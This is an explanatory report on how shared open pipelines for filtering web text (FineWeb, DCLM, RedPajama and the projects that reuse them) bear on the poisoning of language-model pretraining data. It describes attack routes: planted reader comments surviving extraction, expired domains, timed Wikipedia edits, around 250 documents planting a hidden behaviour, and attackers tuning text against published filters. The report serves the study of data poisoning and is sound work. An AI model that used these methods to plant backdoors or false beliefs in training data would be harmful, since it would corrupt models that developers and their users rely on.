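# Shared open filtering tools and the poisoning of language-model training data

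## From web crawl to training text

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from trillions of words of other people's writing, most of it from the public web. Raw web pages make poor training material, so developers run them through a filtering pipeline, a sequence of steps that turns crawled pages into the final training text, called a corpus. Several groups have published their full pipelines, including the code, and other developers reuse parts of them.

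Anyone can put text on the web, and some people may do so to change how future models behave. If many developers clean web text with the same tools, those tools could let such a text into all of their training sets or keep it out of all of them.

### One page on its way through

A hypothetical page on a small gardening site has a menu at the top, an article on pruning apple trees, a dozen readers' comments under the article and a cookie notice at the bottom.

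Most open corpora start with pages collected by the crawler of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has archived the web since 2007 and releases a new snapshot every month or two. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, an account of how the company built a corpus, reports that the April 2024 snapshot contained 2.7 billion pages and 386 tebibytes of HTML, the code from which a browser draws a page. Some firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) points out that few others can afford to, so many corpora start from the same archive.

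Next comes text extraction. A program strips the HTML and tries to keep the article while throwing away the menu and the cookie notice. The comments are a harder case: readers wrote them, not the site's owner, but they sit in the page as ordinary text. (A page that carries someone else's text in this way is a host page for that text.)

The next step is language identification. For FineWeb, a small classifier named fastText estimates how likely it is that the text is English, and the pipeline keeps pages that score at least 0.65. Rule-based filters then apply fixed tests to each document, such as a minimum length or a limit on repeated lines, and a blocklist excludes adult sites. An article of a few hundred words in plain sentences should pass these filters. After these steps, Penedo and colleagues had about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) left from 96 snapshots.

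After the rules have been applied, deduplication removes documents or passages that repeat others exactly or nearly. If three other gardening sites have copied the apple-tree article, FineWeb's pipeline keeps one version per snapshot, chosen at random, so the original may be dropped. Deduplication reduced FineWeb from 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion, and a second batch of rules reduced it to 15 trillion.

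Some pipelines then use a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document, and keep only the documents above a threshold. This can be by far the strictest step. In one well-known pipeline, it keeps only the top tenth of the documents that reach it. If the article passes, its text goes into the corpus, and a model will be trained on it once or a few times.

The order of the steps and the programs used vary a little between pipelines. Most steps evaluate each document as a whole, so if an article on apple trees is good enough, any comments that survived extraction enter the training text with it.

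### Three published pipelines

Three releases supply many of the parts that other developers reuse.

Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, released FineWeb in 2024. The corpus contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The company also released the processing code (a library named datatrove), its test models and FineWeb-Edu, a subset of 1.3 trillion tokens that a classifier rated as highly educational.

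*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes DCLM, short for DataComp for Language Models, a project by researchers from the University of Washington, Apple, the Toyota Research Institute and some twenty other institutions. The group released a raw pool of 240 trillion tokens, the software to filter it, trained models, and DCLM-Baseline, a filtered corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens.

*RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) documents two versions of the RedPajama dataset, which comes from the company Together AI and several universities. The first version reconstructs the data behind Meta's original LLaMA model and has 1.2 trillion tokens. The second has over 100 trillion tokens of mostly unfiltered text from 84 snapshots. About half of that text comes with 46 quality measurements per document, so that users can set their own thresholds.

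### What the filters were built to do

These groups chose their filters to train models that score higher on standard tests for the same amount of computing, not to catch an adversary.

To decide whether a step belonged in the pipeline, Penedo and colleagues trained small models that differed only in whether their data had gone through that step. They then compared the models' average scores on a fixed set of benchmarks covering common sense, science questions and general knowledge. They trained over 70 models this way. "Quality" here means whatever raises the average score. Hugging Face concedes that the term has no good definition and that people cannot always recognize quality by reading a document.

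Li and colleagues applied the same principle at larger scale, running 416 baseline experiments with fixed training recipes and a suite of 53 tests. Human judgments of quality were of little use for picking good training data, but a simple classifier trained on well-chosen examples was effective. With data filtered this way, their seven-billion-parameter model performed about as well across the 53 tests as Meta's Llama 3 8B, using less than a sixth of the computing.

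Choosing filters by their effect on average benchmark scores is a sensible way to build a corpus, but it would almost inevitably miss a poisoning problem. Suppose a few hundred documents, out of billions, cause a model to give a false answer about one company. The benchmark average would not change, so a filter that removed exactly those documents would show no benefit in the test and would be left out of the pipeline.

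Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, observe that the filters target low-quality or unnatural text and that nobody designed them to detect deliberate injections. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, point out that the filters rely on the assumption that a document's surface quality reflects its content. They searched the released FineWeb for pages from a crawler tarpit, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of machine-generated pages. They found one in two snapshots containing more than 443 million documents. Its sentences were grammatical but meaningless fragments, and the language filter had scored the page as English with 98.5% confidence. One such page in 443 million is a very good record if the aim is a useful corpus, but it may not be good enough against an attacker.

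### Poisoned text

Poisoned text is text that someone places where developers will collect it for training, to change how the trained model behaves. That intention distinguishes it from the ordinary spam, errors and nonsense found across the web. Strictly speaking, the tarpit page is not poisoned text, because the tool's main purpose is to waste a crawler's time.

An attacker might want a model to favour one brand, repeat a false claim, or misbehave when a certain phrase appears in a prompt. Researchers had studied such effects for years, but nearly always by starting with poisoned data already in the dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) were the first to show, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, that an outsider can get poisoned data into web-scale datasets.

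One research team described two ways to poison training data. The first exploits datasets that are only lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the content afresh. Some of the domains expire, and anyone who buys one can choose what later users download from it. The team calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images, for $60. Earlier experiments had found that share sufficient for some attacks. The second exploits Wikipedia's predictable schedule for publishing snapshots. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot remains in it even after the live site is corrected. The team did not poison any data, and they informed the maintainers of all ten datasets they had studied. Six adopted integrity checks, which let users verify that a downloaded file matches the original.

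Buying expired domains does not threaten someone who downloads FineWeb, because FineWeb ships as finished text, not as a list of addresses. Graf and colleagues calculate that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind the open Olmo 3 models. Most of a modern corpus is ordinary web pages, where an attacker has no guarantee that a crawler will visit or that a filter will let the text through. The filters therefore matter in a way they did not for Carlini and colleagues. The attacker may need to get only a small number of documents through, since about 250 can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of quite different sizes.

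### Failing together

A common-mode failure occurs when several systems fail at once because they share a part or a cause. The standard example in computing is the software monoculture, which Schneider and Lala (2009) define as a large fraction of computers running the same software. Malware that works on one of these computers works on the others. The security researcher Dan Geer, who had published a paper on monoculture with several colleagues, called it a danger to national security, according to eWeek's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*.

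Researchers have since extended the idea from software to decisions. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that employers who all rank applicants with one algorithm can end up with worse hires as a group than if each had used its own method, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than any of the private ones. This can happen without an attack or sudden shock, because employers who share an algorithm all misjudge the same applicants instead of making different mistakes. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Bommasani and colleagues (2022) devised a way to measure how far systems with shared components or training data reject the same individuals.

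When developers filter a corpus, the main error to worry about is admitting a planted text. Suppose five developers each build a corpus, and a planted text has a 10% chance of getting past any given filter. If all five use the same filter, there is a 10% chance that the text enters every corpus and a 90% chance that it enters none. If they use five filters whose errors are independent, the chance that it enters all five falls to one in 100,000, but the chance that it enters at least one rises to 41%. The expected number of poisoned corpora is 0.5 in both cases, but sharing a filter makes it more likely that either all the corpora are poisoned or none are.

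Real corpora can fail together at two separate layers. One is the crawled pages. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies every document in DCLM and FineWeb and 97% of those in Dolma 3. A page that enters the archive becomes raw material for all three, even if each developer filters it differently.

The other layer is the filters that developers apply to those pages. These filters are only partly shared. FineWeb and DCLM both took rules from RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus, but they use different programs for extraction and deduplication, and only DCLM-Baseline adds a quality classifier. These differences greatly affect what gets through. Zhang and colleagues collected prose from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers fluent text with deliberate errors, and ran it through reconstructions of three pipelines. The FineWeb pipeline kept 13.0% of it, the pipeline for the older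 corpus C4 kept 50.8%, and the DCLM pipeline kept 0.1%. But the DCLM pipeline also kept only 1.2% of a sample of text that FineWeb had already accepted, so it rejects nearly everything, not just poisoned text.

DCLM's raw pool stops before 2023, so developers who download that corpus won't receive text planted today. But a developer who runs DCLM's released filtering code on this year's crawl snapshots will get whatever planted text the filters don't remove.

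### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that shared filters protect everyone at once. Bruce Schneier, a former co-author of Geer's, later listed flaws in the monoculture argument in *Software Monoculture*, on his site Schneier on Security. He wrote that one system secured by experts is far safer than two maintained by less expert people, and that a varied network is only about as secure as its weakest part. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, likewise thought that the conventional fear of monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads", and favoured a monoculture combined with automatically generated variety. On this view, a widely used pipeline is the best place for a defence. Few small teams have the resources to develop a poison detector, but all of them could install one that came with the next version of datatrove.

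The rival hypothesis is that shared filters expose all their users at once. An attacker can download and study a published filter, and any text that passes it will pass for every developer who runs the same code. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) discuss a similar worry about hiring, that a single algorithm gives applicants "one big target" to aim at. They do not find this a compelling reason to prefer variety, because people can still game one system among many, and a shared algorithm that averages many others' scores might make gaming less worthwhile. Graf and colleagues expect that open pipelines could help attackers refine their text, but leave open by how much.

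Both hypotheses assume that the filters can distinguish planted text from the legitimate text around it, or could be trained to. If they cannot, a shared filter gives its users no specific protection against poisoning, and switching to another filter of the same kind may only change which pages are rejected.

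## Which developers reuse the released tools

A flaw in a shared filter affects only the training data that the filter was used on. The best evidence of how widely a filter is used comes from developers' own reports on their training data, though "using FineWeb" means quite different things in different reports.

Developers can reuse released tools in five ways, from closest to loosest. In the closest, a developer downloads a finished dataset and trains on it, inheriting every decision built into the original pipeline, including the mistakes. A developer can instead run only a released classifier on other text, train a new classifier by the published recipe, or copy rules and thresholds. In the loosest, two pipelines have no filter in common but may still use the same language identifier, use the same language model to label examples, or treat Wikipedia as the standard for good text.

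How much developers reuse affects how similar their corpora are in what gets through filtering. Developers who take the same dataset have the same documents. Those who run the same classifier get the same score for a planted text, but their thresholds may differ. If a developer retrains the classifier or rewrites the rules, the scores can differ too.

### Taking the finished dataset

Open-1B, a small language model from the company Gensyn, relies almost entirely on filtering done by other developers. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists four public sources for the model's pool of 450 billion tokens. DCLM-Baseline supplies 66.7% and FineWeb-Edu 13.3%, and the rest is code, science and mathematics. The team relied on the quality pipelines of these releases and added three light filters: a minimum educational score for the FineWeb-Edu documents, a licence and size limit for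 code, and the removal of empty documents. It did not deduplicate across sources, so a page in both DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu can appear twice in the training text.

Gensyn built this model for people who worry about tampering. Anyone can replay a single training step on ordinary hardware and check that the result matches the published run bit for bit. Donaghy and colleagues give hidden backdoors as one reason for wanting this. But a replay only confirms that Gensyn trained the model on the text it declared. It cannot reveal whether someone planted part of that text before the DCLM group or Hugging Face processed it. For that, Open-1B depends on filters that its makers did not run. (The release does include the whole dataset in a fixed order, so if a planted document came to light later, an auditor could find the step at which it entered training.)

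*EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes the same approach at a larger scale, in a model with 16 billion parameters that the Italian firm Engineering Group trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. FineWeb-Edu made up 52% of the first pretraining stage, 48% of the second and 21% of the third. FineWeb-2, Hugging Face's multilingual counterpart to FineWeb, supplied text in Italian and other Romance languages. Weighted by stage length, the two datasets account for about 71% of the pretraining tokens. The team chose not to design its own cleaning pipeline because the existing ones were well established, transparent and legally clear. It did add a filter that scores documents for copyright risk, which is a different problem from planted text.

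Developers also reuse datasets indirectly, as parts of other datasets. To teach EngGPT2 to handle long documents, its developers used a data mixture that the Allen Institute for AI had released with its OLMo 2 models. That mixture contains web pages from DCLM, so text that DCLM's classifier selected can reach EngGPT2 by a route that the list of pretraining datasets does not show.

IBM also started from a finished dataset, but filtered it further. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) describes how IBM cut the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb to about 10 trillion with further deduplication and new quality filters. Models trained on the result scored 2.73 percentage points higher on average across 11 benchmarks than models trained on FineWeb, and IBM uses the dataset for its Granite models. Because these steps only remove text, a planted text that FineWeb rejected stays out of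 GneissWeb, and one that FineWeb accepted has to pass IBM's filters as well.

### Running a released classifier on other text

Developers can use a released classifier to filter new text, which they can't do with a finished dataset. They can require text to pass more than one classifier, or merge filtered datasets so that text needs to pass only one. In *IMU-1*, an account of a 430-million-parameter model, independent researcher Grigorev (2026) took text that DCLM's classifier had already accepted and scored it again with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which rates educational quality from 0 to 5. He kept documents above 2.75 for the first training stage and above 3.2 for the second, so web pages from this source had to satisfy both classifiers. IMU-1 also draws on Zyda-2, which, according to Emami Gohari and colleagues, merges DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and two other corpora, so some Zyda-2 text may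 have passed only one of the two classifiers.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens from 99 Common Crawl snapshots, including 1.9 trillion that a language model wrote by rephrasing web documents. The team scored every document with DCLM's released classifier and two of its own. For each classifier, they divided the documents into 20 groups of about equal size by score. They then gave each document the highest group number it had received from any of the three, so a high enough score from one classifier puts a document in the top group. The team combined classifiers to find more good text, because DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers each identified only about 10% of what the team counted as high quality.

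The full Nemotron-CC dataset includes text from all five quality levels, so a low score does not by itself keep a document out. The scores do determine which documents enter a smaller high-quality subset of 1.1 trillion tokens, and they let developers who use the full dataset choose how much to train on each level.

GneissWeb also uses DCLM's classifier, as one of several filters on text that FineWeb had already accepted. The same released classifier therefore helps select the text in at least three corpora besides DCLM's own. IMU-1 uses DCLM text that the classifier has already filtered, IBM applies it to FineWeb's text for GneissWeb, and NVIDIA applies it to raw crawl text.

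NeMo Curator, NVIDIA's open library for preparing training data, makes these classifiers easy to run. It includes Hugging Face's original FineWeb-Edu classifier and the two variants that NVIDIA trained, according to NVIDIA's documentation page *nemo_curator.stages.text.classifiers.fineweb_edu*. A developer who calls one of them also gets its default settings, including how much of each document the classifier processes. The classifiers' inclusion in the library doesn't show how commonly developers reuse them.

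### Retraining a classifier by the published recipe

FineWeb-Edu came with a filtering method that other teams can reuse with different models or data. A large language model grades a sample of web pages for educational value, a small model learns to predict those grades, and the small model then scores the remaining pages. Hugging Face used Meta's Llama-3-70B as the grader.

Su and colleagues at NVIDIA built Nemotron-CC's two new classifiers with Hugging Face's 460,000 sample documents and 0-to-5 scale, but replaced Llama as the grader. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B graded the documents for one classifier, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B graded them for the other. Emami Gohari and colleagues at IBM kept less of the original. They had Mixtral 8x22B grade 600,000 FineWeb documents with a prompt similar to FineWeb-Edu's. As good examples, they used 10,000 of the best-graded documents and 190,000 synthetic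 ones, such as textbook passages and blog posts that another Mistral model had written. As bad examples, they used 200,000 documents with low grades.

Developers have also applied the recipe to other languages. Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2026), in *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, used FineWeb-Edu's five-point scale on the Romanian part of FineWeb-2. They compared candidate graders on 50 Romanian pages they had annotated themselves and 50 translated FineWeb-Edu pages that kept the original classifier's scores. The English classifier's scores therefore helped determine their choice, Google's Gemma-3-12B, which graded over a million Romanian texts. They trained a small Romanian model on those grades and kept documents that it scored at 3.5 or higher. An older Llama model did better on Romanian versions of three benchmarks after further training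 on this text than after training on unfiltered text.

A retrained classifier can still favor different topics from the original. Pages about food and dining make up similar shares of the unfiltered Romanian and English text, but filtering raised their share in the Romanian data and lowered it in the English data. The classifier isn't necessarily the cause, since Romanian food pages may simply be more instructive. Either way, a shared training method is much weaker evidence that two corpora will admit the same planted text than a shared classifier would be.

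### Copying rules and sharing ancestors

Gaperon, a family of French-English models from the French research institute Inria, reuses data and filtering rules from other projects. For French, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (*Gaperon*, 2025) started with all the French text in RedPajama-V2. They recomputed that dataset's quality measurements the way FineWeb does, for consistency, and then applied FineWeb's rules with French stop words (very common words such as articles and prepositions). This cut the text from 5.8 trillion tokens to 3.5 trillion, before deduplication. For English, they started with the TxT360 dataset, partly because its filters resemble FineWeb's.

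Godey and colleagues built their own classifier. They had Llama-3.1-70B grade 500,000 documents for accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness, then trained a small multilingual model on the grades. They avoided educational value, the standard behind FineWeb-Edu, because they think it selects text that resembles the benchmarks and produces models that are too specialized in them. They then trained four small models, each on 50 billion tokens, to compare FineWeb-Edu with three versions of TxT360. FineWeb-Edu and the top tenth of TxT360, as ranked by their own classifier, gave the best results, and they put both into the training mix despite their doubts about FineWeb-Edu.

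The most widely copied rules are older than all three releases. They come from MassiveWeb, a corpus that DeepMind described in 2021, and limit things like document length and repetition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the open-weight model developer Reflection, lists the pipelines of DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and OLMo 3 among those that apply such rules early. Reflection says it dropped the standard version of the rules because it would have removed most of the company's technical text. NVIDIA's team kept the rules from MassiveWeb and from C4, an older Google corpus, but recommends applying them only to documents that its classifiers score poorly.

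Nearly every pipeline shares tools with others. FineWeb, NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC and Reflection's Beam, for example, all use fastText to identify languages. FineWeb sets its threshold for English at 0.65, while Nemotron-CC sets it at 0.3 and adds a second language detector. FineWeb therefore drops an English page that fastText scores at 0.5, but the same page passes the fastText test in Nemotron-CC. Beam uses fastText to sort pages into English and non-English branches, so a misclassified page may still reach the corpus through the other branch.

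Llama models with 70 billion parameters graded the examples used to train both the FineWeb-Edu and Gaperon classifiers, though the two projects used different versions and asked different questions. Wikipedia has been a common standard for longer. CCNet, a pipeline behind both RedPajama datasets, favours pages that resemble Wikipedia, and the first RedPajama dataset added a classifier that looks for pages similar to Wikipedia articles or the sources they cite. Gaperon's French text came with a measure of similarity to Wikipedia, which Gaperon combined with its own classifier's scores. NVIDIA's filters for low-scoring text include one trained on Wikipedia and books. A shared standard of good writing could make filters err in the same direction, but it is weak evidence that they will accept the same document, because they differ in so many other ways.

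The table shows what each project reports about its web text.

| Project | Finished data | Released classifier | Newly trained classifier | Rules and ancestors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donaghy and colleagues: Open-1B | DCLM-Baseline, FineWeb-Edu | Only through the datasets | None reported | Only through the datasets |
| Ciarfaglia and colleagues: EngGPT2 | FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb-2; some DCLM text at second hand | Only through the datasets | None reported | Only through the datasets |
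| Grigorev: IMU-1 | DCLM, Zyda-2 | FineWeb-Edu's, run on DCLM text | None for general quality | Mostly through the datasets |
| Emami Gohari and colleagues: GneissWeb | FineWeb | DCLM's, run on FineWeb | Prompt similar to FineWeb-Edu's, Mixtral grades | FineWeb's, through the dataset |
| Su and colleagues: Nemotron-CC | None for the web text | DCLM's, run on Common Crawl | FineWeb-Edu's recipe with two new graders | C4 and MassiveWeb rules on low-scoring text; fastText; Wikipedia |
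| Godey and colleagues: Gaperon | FineWeb-Edu, TxT360, French RedPajama-V2 | Only through the datasets | Own criteria, Llama-3.1-70B grades | FineWeb's rules in French; Wikipedia |
| Negoiță and colleagues: Romanian dataset | Romanian FineWeb-2 | Scores used to help choose a grader | FineWeb-Edu's scale, Gemma grades | Through FineWeb-2 |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*: Beam | None reported for English web text | Tested DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's, used neither | Own labels | fastText; OLMo 3's method of repeating good text |

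Projects with small training budgets tend to use finished datasets, and projects with very large budgets build their own. Eight projects are too few to establish a trend, but there is good reason to expect one. Su and colleagues estimate that, without near-duplicates, DCLM-Baseline contains about 1 trillion tokens and FineWeb-Edu 0.2 trillion. A model that trains on 15 trillion tokens would go through the DCLM text about fifteen times, and earlier research found diminishing returns after about four passes. Gensyn trained on 400 billion tokens, so it did not have this problem.

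Developers who avoid the finished dataset because of its size may still use the classifier, though. NVIDIA trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, nearly half of them from Nemotron-CC, a dataset for which DCLM's classifier helped score every document.

### Reflection tests the shared classifiers

Beam is the clearest evidence that not all developers rely on the same filters. Reflection trained the model, which has 501 billion parameters (about 23 billion active for any one token), on 23.8 trillion tokens. The web text came from outside suppliers and a selected part of Common Crawl, totaling 245 billion raw pages. Reflection extracted the text with its own program and developed separate filters for mathematics, code, science and general English.

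Reflection planned to divide English web text into quality tiers and repeat the better ones more often, so it needed a classifier that could reliably rank documents from worst to best. Before training its own, it tested the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers, both already released, on a small set of documents with clear good or bad labels.

It measured the results by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen good document above a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counted as half. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so nobody has to choose a threshold. DCLM's classifier reached 0.65, while FineWeb-Edu's reached 0.52, barely better than chance.

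Those two numbers are easy to over-read. Reflection picked the documents by hand to expose particular failures, such as the handling of well-written pages on taboo subjects. FineWeb-Edu's classifier looks for educational value, so it may rank a document differently from Reflection's labels and still be doing its job. On two other tests it did better than DCLM's:

| Test | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Reflection's fastText classifier | Reflection's final classifier |
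|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked difficult documents (AUC) | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.913 |
| Ordinary web documents (AUC) | 0.595 | 0.664 | 0.850 | 0.949 |
| Ranking of about 100 documents (Spearman correlation) | 0.017 | 0.371 | 0.687 | 0.878 |

The last row gives the Spearman correlation between two rankings, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they have no consistent relation. DCLM's classifier scored 0.017, so its ranking was almost unrelated to the reference.

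The comparison favored Reflection's own classifiers. For the ordinary web documents and the ranking, language models that Reflection had set up as judges supplied the correct answers. Reflection had also trained its classifiers on several hundred thousand labels from a judge of this kind, so some of their lead comes from having learned to agree with it. The hand-picked set is a better check. The judge agreed closely with its labels (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.82 out of 1), and Reflection had tuned the judge mainly on other examples. It is also useful to compare Reflection's fastText classifier with DCLM's, since both are the same simple kind of program. With new training examples, the score on the difficult documents rose from 0.65 to 0.75.

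The company put most weight on a test that doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. It used each classifier to sort the same English web corpus into tiers, repeated the better tiers on the same schedule, and trained a series of models of increasing size on each version. It then compared compute efficiency:

compute efficiency = C_base(L) / C

Here L is the loss, or prediction error, that a model reaches on held-out text after using an amount of compute C, and C_base(L) is the compute the baseline would need to reach the same loss. With DCLM's ranking as the baseline, Reflection's final classifier scored 1.35 on general web text, averaged over the model sizes. This means that training on DCLM's ranking would have taken about 35% more compute to reach the same loss. The gain is large, since Reflection treats differences of up to 5% as noise. The test applied DCLM's classifier to Reflection's web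 text and did not include the DCLM-Baseline dataset.

A saving of that size gives a developer with a large budget a strong commercial reason to stop using the shared classifiers, and a corpus filtered differently is less likely to contain exactly the same planted texts. But the gain is in the quality of ordinary text, and Reflection's comparison did not measure how many planted documents each classifier would reject. A classifier that is better at recognizing good writing might be just as likely to accept well-written false text. Beam's schedule could also magnify such a mistake, since it repeats the best-ranked text up to about twice.

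### What the closed laboratories disclose

The developers discussed so far chose to describe their training data. The companies behind the most widely used models disclose much less, and the public information about their data is mostly limited to general descriptions.

Donaghy and colleagues class OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as closed because users can send them requests but cannot learn how the companies trained them. Gensyn promotes a more open alternative, so it is not a neutral observer. Neither its account nor the other reports identify a released quality classifier in any of these companies' pipelines. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers, so the companies do not necessarily share Common Crawl as a source. The same planted page could still reach several crawlers, because they all visit the public web.

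Open pipelines share some filtering rules that Google's researchers created for earlier datasets. C4 came from Google, and MassiveWeb came from DeepMind, which Google owns. These origins don't show whether Google still uses the rules for Gemini.

Meta has disclosed more, describing the original LLaMA's training data in enough detail for the RedPajama project to attempt a reconstruction. For Llama 3, however, Emami Gohari and colleagues found that the dataset was inaccessible and that there was little information on how Meta had made it. Su and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 report as an example of using hand-written filters and quality classifiers trained on labelled documents. This doesn't show that Meta uses the DCLM or FineWeb-Edu versions of these filters.

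DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team release their models' weights for anyone to download and run. Donaghy and colleagues note that developers in this group discuss some of their data and methods and keep others proprietary. Ciarfaglia and colleagues put Qwen3's training set at 36 trillion tokens, but the filters used to produce it can't be identified from a token count. The weights are little help either, because they don't include a list of the documents removed before training.

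Closed laboratories may reuse the released filters, but no documentation confirms or rules this out. Reports from open developers give conflicting evidence about what closed laboratories are likely to do. NVIDIA used DCLM's classifier despite having ample resources, while Reflection tested the same classifier and built a better one. These reports are also a skewed sample, because teams that train on public datasets can describe their data freely, while teams with private pipelines have a competitive reason not to.

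## Text extraction and rule-based filters

The extractor, the program that strips a page's HTML, runs before the filters, so any text it drops reaches neither the filters nor the corpus.

### What the extractors keep

Common Crawl releases each snapshot as WARC files, which contain the full HTML, and as WET files, which contain a plain-text version of every page. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner et al., 2026) reports that C4, RedPajama and the first Dolma corpus started from the WET text. Hugging Face suspected that WET files keep too many menus, so it processed one 2019 snapshot from both formats. The WET version was larger (254 billion tokens against 200 billion) but of much worse quality, and much of the extra text was page boilerplate.

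More recent pipelines run a separate extractor on the raw HTML. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC uses jusText, which cuts a page into blocks and classifies each as main text or boilerplate by its length, share of links and stop words. Hugging Face's FineWeb uses Trafilatura, which has its own rules and falls back on jusText or another library. Hugging Face set it to extract less text but more accurately. DCLM and Dolma 3 use Resiliparse, which applies simpler rules to HTML tags and text patterns and is much faster. According to its manual, *HTML2Text*, Resiliparse's main-content mode removes navigation, sidebars, footers, some ads and any invisible elements it can detect without rendering the page.

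The extractor also determines whether readers' comments are kept, and both tools let the developer choose. *Trafilatura* (Barbaresi, 2021) lists comments among the things the software extracts, and the software's *Core functions* documentation describes an option for including them. Resiliparse has a similar option to treat comment sections as main content. Knowing which extractor was used is therefore not enough to tell whether the comments under the apple-tree article reached a corpus. When Graf and colleagues ran Resiliparse on pages with simulated planted comments, 71.9% of the comments survived extraction.

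Advertisements from automated ad networks rarely reach the text extractor. Browsers load them by running the page's JavaScript, but Common Crawl stores the HTML before any script runs, so the archived page has only an empty slot where the ad would go. Some other crawlers run the scripts and capture the ads, so the choice of extractor would matter for their pages.

Developers have mostly chosen extractors by looking at sample output or comparing speed and yield. *FLUX* (2026) compares extractors on 10,000 WARC files. Resiliparse produced 279.4 billion tokens in 6.6 hours, while Trafilatura produced 136.7 billion in 47.3 hours. Benchmark scores give little reason to prefer one extractor over another. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), models trained on text from Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText scored between 44.0% and 44.7%, compared with 40.6% for WET text.

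Although these scores are similar, the pages that get through differ greatly. Li and colleagues extracted text from the same crawled pages with all three programs and ran DCLM's filters and deduplication on each version. Of the pages that survived in at least one version, only 39% survived in more than one. Deduplication may explain a little of this, since it can keep different copies of the same text in different versions, but deduplicating the combined data again removed only 7–8% of the tokens.

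Extraction can change the result of a later filter because several rules count short lines without full stops, such as leftover menu lines. Two developers who use different extractors can therefore apply the same filters to the same snapshot and keep quite different pages. This makes a shared classifier somewhat less likely to admit the same planted page everywhere, although the experiment included no planted text.

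Li and colleagues suggest combining the pages that survive filtering with each of three extractors, which increased DCLM's yield by up to 71%, or 58% after extra deduplication. However, a planted page would then need to survive filtering with only one extractor.

### The rules and their cut-offs

FineWeb combines rules from several earlier corpora, and Penedo and colleagues measured how much text many of them remove.

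The blocklist checks only a page's address, so it can exclude a known adult site but can't single out a comment on a respectable gardening site. For language, Dolma 3 uses the same 0.65 cut-off as FineWeb and also requires at least two English stop words, according to Graf and colleagues.

The MassiveWeb rules measure simple properties of the whole document:

- **Length.** Very short documents are often error messages or fragments of a page.
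- **Mean word length.** An unusual average suggests codes, web addresses or words that have run together.
- **Symbols per word.** A high ratio suggests decoration or debris from the page's layout.
- **Stop words.** Connected English prose can hardly avoid words like "the" and "of", but a list of keywords can.
- **Repetition.** Spam and automatically generated pages often repeat the same lines or phrases.

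C4's rules drop lines that don't end in a punctuation mark, that mention JavaScript, or that contain cookie or terms-of-use notices. They also drop whole documents that are too short or contain a curly bracket (common in program code) or the placeholder text "lorem ipsum". The punctuation rule gave the largest gain on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, but removed about 30% of all tokens. Penedo and colleagues left out the punctuation rule and adopted the others, which together removed about 7%.

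They then looked for new rules by comparing a better and a worse version of the same 2013 snapshot. The worse version contained more ads, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted text. They computed over 50 statistics for both, picked those whose distributions differed most, and set cut-offs where the worse version had more documents. This gave 16 candidate rules. They trained small models on the filtered data and kept three of the rules, which together removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

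| FineWeb rule | Origin | Removes text if | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | RefinedWeb's setup | English score is below 0.65 | Not given separately |
| Length, symbols, stop words and similar | MassiveWeb | It fails the original thresholds | Not given separately |
| Curly bracket | C4 | One appears | 2.8% |
| Word lengths | C4 | It fails C4's limits | 4.3% |
| JavaScript, policy notices, "lorem ipsum" | C4 | One appears | Under 0.5% each |
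| Line endings | FineWeb | At most 12% of lines end with punctuation | 10.14% |
| Duplicated lines | FineWeb, stricter than MassiveWeb | They hold at least 10% of characters | 12.47% |
| Short lines | FineWeb | At least 67% of lines have under 30 characters | 3.73% |

Penedo and colleagues found the three new rules by comparing two versions of the snapshot. The rules separate tidy text from untidy text because that was the main difference between the versions. If both versions had contained equal numbers of false statements, no statistic that tracked falsehood would have stood out.

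### How the rules spread

The C4 rules date from 2019. DeepMind wrote the MassiveWeb rules to filter training data for its Gopher model, so developers also call them the Gopher rules. RefinedWeb, the dataset for the Falcon models, uses rules adapted from DeepMind's, and FineWeb and DCLM use rules from RefinedWeb. The first Dolma corpus uses rules from both C4 and DeepMind.

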